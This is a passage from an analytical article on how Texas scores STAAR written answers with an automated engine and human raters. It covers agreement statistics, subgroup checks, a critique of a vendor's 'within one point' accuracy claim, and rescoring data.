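| All sent to people | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |
| Not sent to people | 4,672,391 | 2,280,473 | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

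The agency's introduction gives the engine's share as 72.2%, but that figure covers only short answers. Low-confidence answers make up 16% instead of 10% because the original and refitted versions each flagged 10%, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

About 320,000 essays, a tenth of the total, got an automatic zero, including nearly one in six in third grade. These essays never enter the random check, so the agreement figures do not cover them. The word limit is hard to object to, since eight words can't make an essay. The copying rule, which accounts for about 125,000 of the zeros, is more debatable. Human raters have a code for answers that lack any original writing, but an essay that is 80% copied may still contain a few of the student's own sentences. Having people read a few hundred of the essays zeroed for copying would show whether the rule is too strict.

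### The raters behind the scores

Raters need a four-year college degree and can work from anywhere in the United States or Puerto Rico. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* (2024), they train online at their own pace, with supervisors available. The training follows the usual steps, and the practice sets include borderline answers. Pearson dismisses anyone who fails the qualifying test twice.

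The agreed scores come from "anchor approval meetings", where Texas teachers and staff from the Texas Education Agency and Pearson discuss answers from field tests. According to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), these meetings set the boundaries between score points and produce the notes that explain each score to new raters. They also supply the seeded answers, which Texas calls validity responses. If a rater keeps missing the agreed scores on these after retraining, Pearson dismisses the rater and has others rescore the answers that rater had scored.

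Essays scored by humans normally get two readings, but only a quarter of short answers are due a second one. If the two scores for a short answer differ at all, the answer goes to an expert. Most human scores for short answers are therefore one person's judgement. If a supervisor checks an answer, the supervisor's score replaces the rater's.

### How closely the engine matches the raters

The state's thresholds come mostly from a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues. The table gives averages over the eight essays in the random sample, calculated from the Texas Education Agency's results.

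| | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between two raters | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| QWK between first model and first rater | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| QWK between second model and second rater | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| QWK between engine's total and raters' total | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Exact agreement between two raters | 64% | 69% |
| Exact agreement between engine's total and raters' total | 54% | 58% |

Exact agreement is lower for the totals because they have more possible values, 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions.

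The state has no second human total to compare with the first, so for totals it falls back on the minimum QWK of 0.70. That is a very low bar, because a single extra rater would reach about 0.82 with the raters' total for ideas and 0.76 for conventions, according to Uto's formula for the human-like ceiling.

A better standard is a second pair of raters, because the engine's total replaces two readings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two pairs should agree at about 0.87 for ideas and 0.83 for conventions, and the engine reached 0.88 and 0.84. On an ordinary essay, it agrees with a pair of trained Texas raters about as closely as another pair would. The formula slightly underestimates how closely a second pair could agree, because expert rulings make the totals a little more reliable than a plain sum.

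The SMD was within the 0.15 limit for every total. The largest was for third-grade conventions, where the engine's average was 0.10 standard deviations below the raters'. Two of the 32 separate models exceeded the limit. One averaged 0.20 below the raters on third-grade conventions and the other 0.23 above them on seventh-grade conventions, but in both cases the partner model offset much of the difference.

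The agency repeated these checks for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and English learners. Averaged over the eight essays, QWK ranged from 0.82 to 0.84 for conventions and from 0.87 to 0.89 for ideas, and no group's average SMD was larger than 0.04. The widest gap on a single essay was in conventions, where the engine scored white third graders 0.15 standard deviations lower than the raters did. It scored seventh-grade English learners 0.10 standard deviations higher than the raters did in conventions. These gaps are small but real, since even the smallest sample of English learners for any essay, about 5,900, gives a margin of error below 0.02.

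The raters also agreed less with each other on low-confidence essays, where the QWK between two raters fell to 0.53 for ideas and 0.41 for conventions. Part of the fall reflects the narrower range of scores in this group, but exact agreement on ideas also dropped, from 64% to 54%. The engine's totals had a QWK of 0.66 with the raters' totals for ideas and 0.54 for conventions, while a second pair of raters would reach about 0.69 and 0.58. By this measure, sending these essays to people improves the scores only a little. The stronger reason to do it is that the engine's average scores were sometimes far off, by 0.41 standard deviations too low for conventions in English I and 0.33 too high for ideas in fourth grade.

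### Why "within one point" is a weak claim

Companies often report adjacent agreement, the share of answers on which two scores are equal or one point apart:

$$\text{AA} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } |a_i - b_i| \le 1}{n}$$

CoGrader, a company that sells an AI grader to teachers, announced in November 2026 that its software came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers (*CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, EdTech Chronicle, 2026). The figure was 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays.

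STAAR's short answers are worth one or two points. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two scores are within one point of each other. On a scale from 0 to 2, two scores differ by more than one point only when one is 0 and the other is 2. A program that gave every short answer a 1 would therefore be within one point 100% of the time, which is higher than the company's 99.7%.

The same program would do well on essays too. It would always be within a point on conventions, and on ideas it would be off by more than a point only when the rater gave a 3. In spring 2024 roughly 13% of raters' ideas scores were 3s, so the program would be within a point on about 87% of essays. CoGrader's answers came from published scoring guides and rater-training materials, which illustrate every score point and so probably contain a larger share of 3s. If a quarter of the ideas scores were 3s, the program would be within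 a point on only 75% of essays. The 96.0% for essays is therefore better evidence than the 99.7% for short answers, but both are weaker evidence than they seem.

A one-point difference also means more on a short scale than on a long one. The engine's total for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, was within one point of the raters' total on about 90% of the state's random sample. Agreement within one point is harder to reach on that scale than on the scales that mostly stop at 1 or 2, where the rate was 98%.

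CoGrader's chief executive, Gil Flores, defended the measure as the standard the state uses for two human raters. That is true for essays, where the state accepts a one-point gap between raters, but it sends a short answer to an expert if the raters differ at all.

CoGrader's exact agreement rate, 80.4%, is more informative. The company compares it with a range of 63% to 75% for two trained raters. But in spring 2024 two raters matched on an average of 85% of short answers to the reading and writing questions, so a fair comparison would separate the types of question. Answers in scoring guides also tend to be clearer than answers from live tests, because a committee chose them as examples. The grader also uses the state's scoring guides as calibration material, so if any of the test answers were among the examples it received, it already had their correct scores. These doubts matter less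 for the product's actual use, since teachers apply it to practice writing and review each score.

### Checking the engine against the raters who trained it

The random check in Texas is strong evidence only about whether the engine gives the scores that this season's raters would give. Cambium used only about 12% of the random sample's essays to refit the models, so most of the essays in the check had not been used to fit them. The sample is also very large, and the raters scored it without seeing the engine's scores.

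One weakness of Cambium's refitting is that the engine learned from relatively few of the essays that people find hardest to score. Human scores take time to arrive, and the essays available at that point were mainly ones on which the two raters had agreed. The raters' QWK for ideas was 0.83 in that set, compared with 0.77 in the whole random sample. The English II models were also built from a set of only 2,515 essays, 70% of them used for fitting, and helped to score 458,201 students. In the agency's more recent account, reported in *Making the Grade* (Seamon, 2026), it trains an engine on 3,000 human-scored essays, and pauses and redoes the scoring if the engine's scores don't match human scores.

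The check cannot reveal an error that the raters share, because Cambium trained the engine on their scores. If the anchor meetings were too harsh on essays that argue by telling a story, the raters and the engine would both be too harsh on them, and the engine would still pass every threshold. In Texas, a group that includes teachers sets the standard, which gives some protection that England's exam boards lack because they rely on a single principal examiner. But the group's mistakes would still affect both the raters' scores and the engine's.

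Refitting also removes a possible warning sign. Suppose the raters in 2024 were half a point more lenient than those who scored the 2022 field test. The original engine would score essays half a point lower than the new raters, and the gap would need explaining. Refitting makes the engine as lenient as the raters, so the gap disappears. The state has a good reason to refit, since students write differently in a real test than in a field test. But the agency's agreement figures for essays all come from the refitted engine. Publishing the original engine's figures as well would help show whether the standard had moved, though a gap could also come from the change in students' writing. Seeded answers are a more direct test of drift, because the committee scored them before the season began.

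To test the standard itself, the state would need raters who learned the rubric elsewhere to rescore some of the random sample. Rescoring a thousand essays would add very little to the 2.7 million answers people already score.

### The dispute over rescoring

Schools complained about the engine after the number of zeros jumped in the first round of computer scoring. The agency pointed to other causes, including the many students retaking the exam. The spring 2024 data suggest that the engine is no more likely than people to give a zero. On the random sample, it gave a total of zero for ideas to about 25% of essays, while the raters gave one to about 29%. However, this comparison leaves out the automatic zeros and comes from a later season.

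Schools can ask for a person to rescore an answer. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune story reprinted by San Angelo LIVE!, gives the number of requests for reading tests as 2,758 in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 requests raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The engine had originally given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%. A separate review in 2026 raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but it covered questions that students answer with a word, number or phrase. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had scored none of those questions.

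Schools choose which tests to send for rescoring, so these numbers do not mean that a fifth of all scores are too low. Districts pay $50 for each rescore that does not raise the score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. At that price, the unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for every score that went up. Districts therefore have good reason to send only tests that look wrong to their teachers or that fall just below a performance level.

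In 2025 Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35% of them received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, about 31% of that year's requests led to a higher score, an estimate based on San Angelo LIVE!'s report that the number of corrections doubled in 2026. Arlington sent tests that its officials thought warranted a human reading, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported increases for 25% of those in grades 3 to 8. Requests tripled in 2026 and the statewide rate fell to about 21%, which would be expected if districts had sent the most promising cases first.

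Rescoring also can't lower a score, so chance alone will produce increases. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the raters' total on 46% of essays, and the raters' total was higher in about half of those cases. If the state had rescored the whole sample and kept only the increases, more than a fifth of the essays would have gained points for ideas alone, even though the engine was not harsher than the raters on average. A success rate of 21% is therefore not evidence that the engine is too severe. Some of the requests will have been for short answers, though, where scorers agree more often and fewer scores would change by chance.

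The score changes also don't show how many scores are wrong, because people reread only the tests that schools chose. In 2026, more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, and there was about one request to reread a test for every 50 taken. Scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers.

### Comparing the engine's corrections with the raters'

The 58% and 42% also can't show whether human scores need correcting more often than the engine's unless we know how many requests concerned each kind of score. If people scored about 28% of the answers in 2026, as they did in 2024, but accounted for 42% of the corrections, human scores would seem to need correcting nearly twice as often, but that calculation leaves out the number of requests. The table shows what the published totals would imply under three assumptions, treating each request as one score.

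| Share of requests that concerned engine scores | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 16% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The engine looks worse if districts sent mostly human-scored tests, but the raters look worse if districts sent engine-scored and human-scored tests in proportion to their numbers.

Even with the right denominators, the comparison would be unfair because people score the harder answers. More than half of the essays that went to people in 2024 were low-confidence. Two raters often disagree on such essays, so a new rater will change many of the scores however careful the first raters were. A fair comparison would use only answers from the random sample, which have both engine and human scores. New raters would score them without knowing where the earlier scores came from, and the state would count decreases as well as increases.

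A recent change in Texas's rules may provide better data. House Bill 8 requires the state to automatically rescore certain reading tests by hand from the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency started early, and since the December 2025 tests, people have rescored the essay of every student one point short of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

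This is fairer than a system that depends on which districts can spare the staff and money to request rescores. But if these rescores, like the requested ones, can only raise a score, they will move many students over the line by luck. Students one point above the line, some of whom also got there by luck, keep their level without a second reading. The share of students who reach each level would therefore rise a little even if nobody wrote any better.

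The automatic rescores make the engine easier to judge because one rule selects every essay, so districts don't have to decide which scores look wrong. The state could publish how many engine scores and how many rater scores changed in each direction, counting the low-confidence essays separately.
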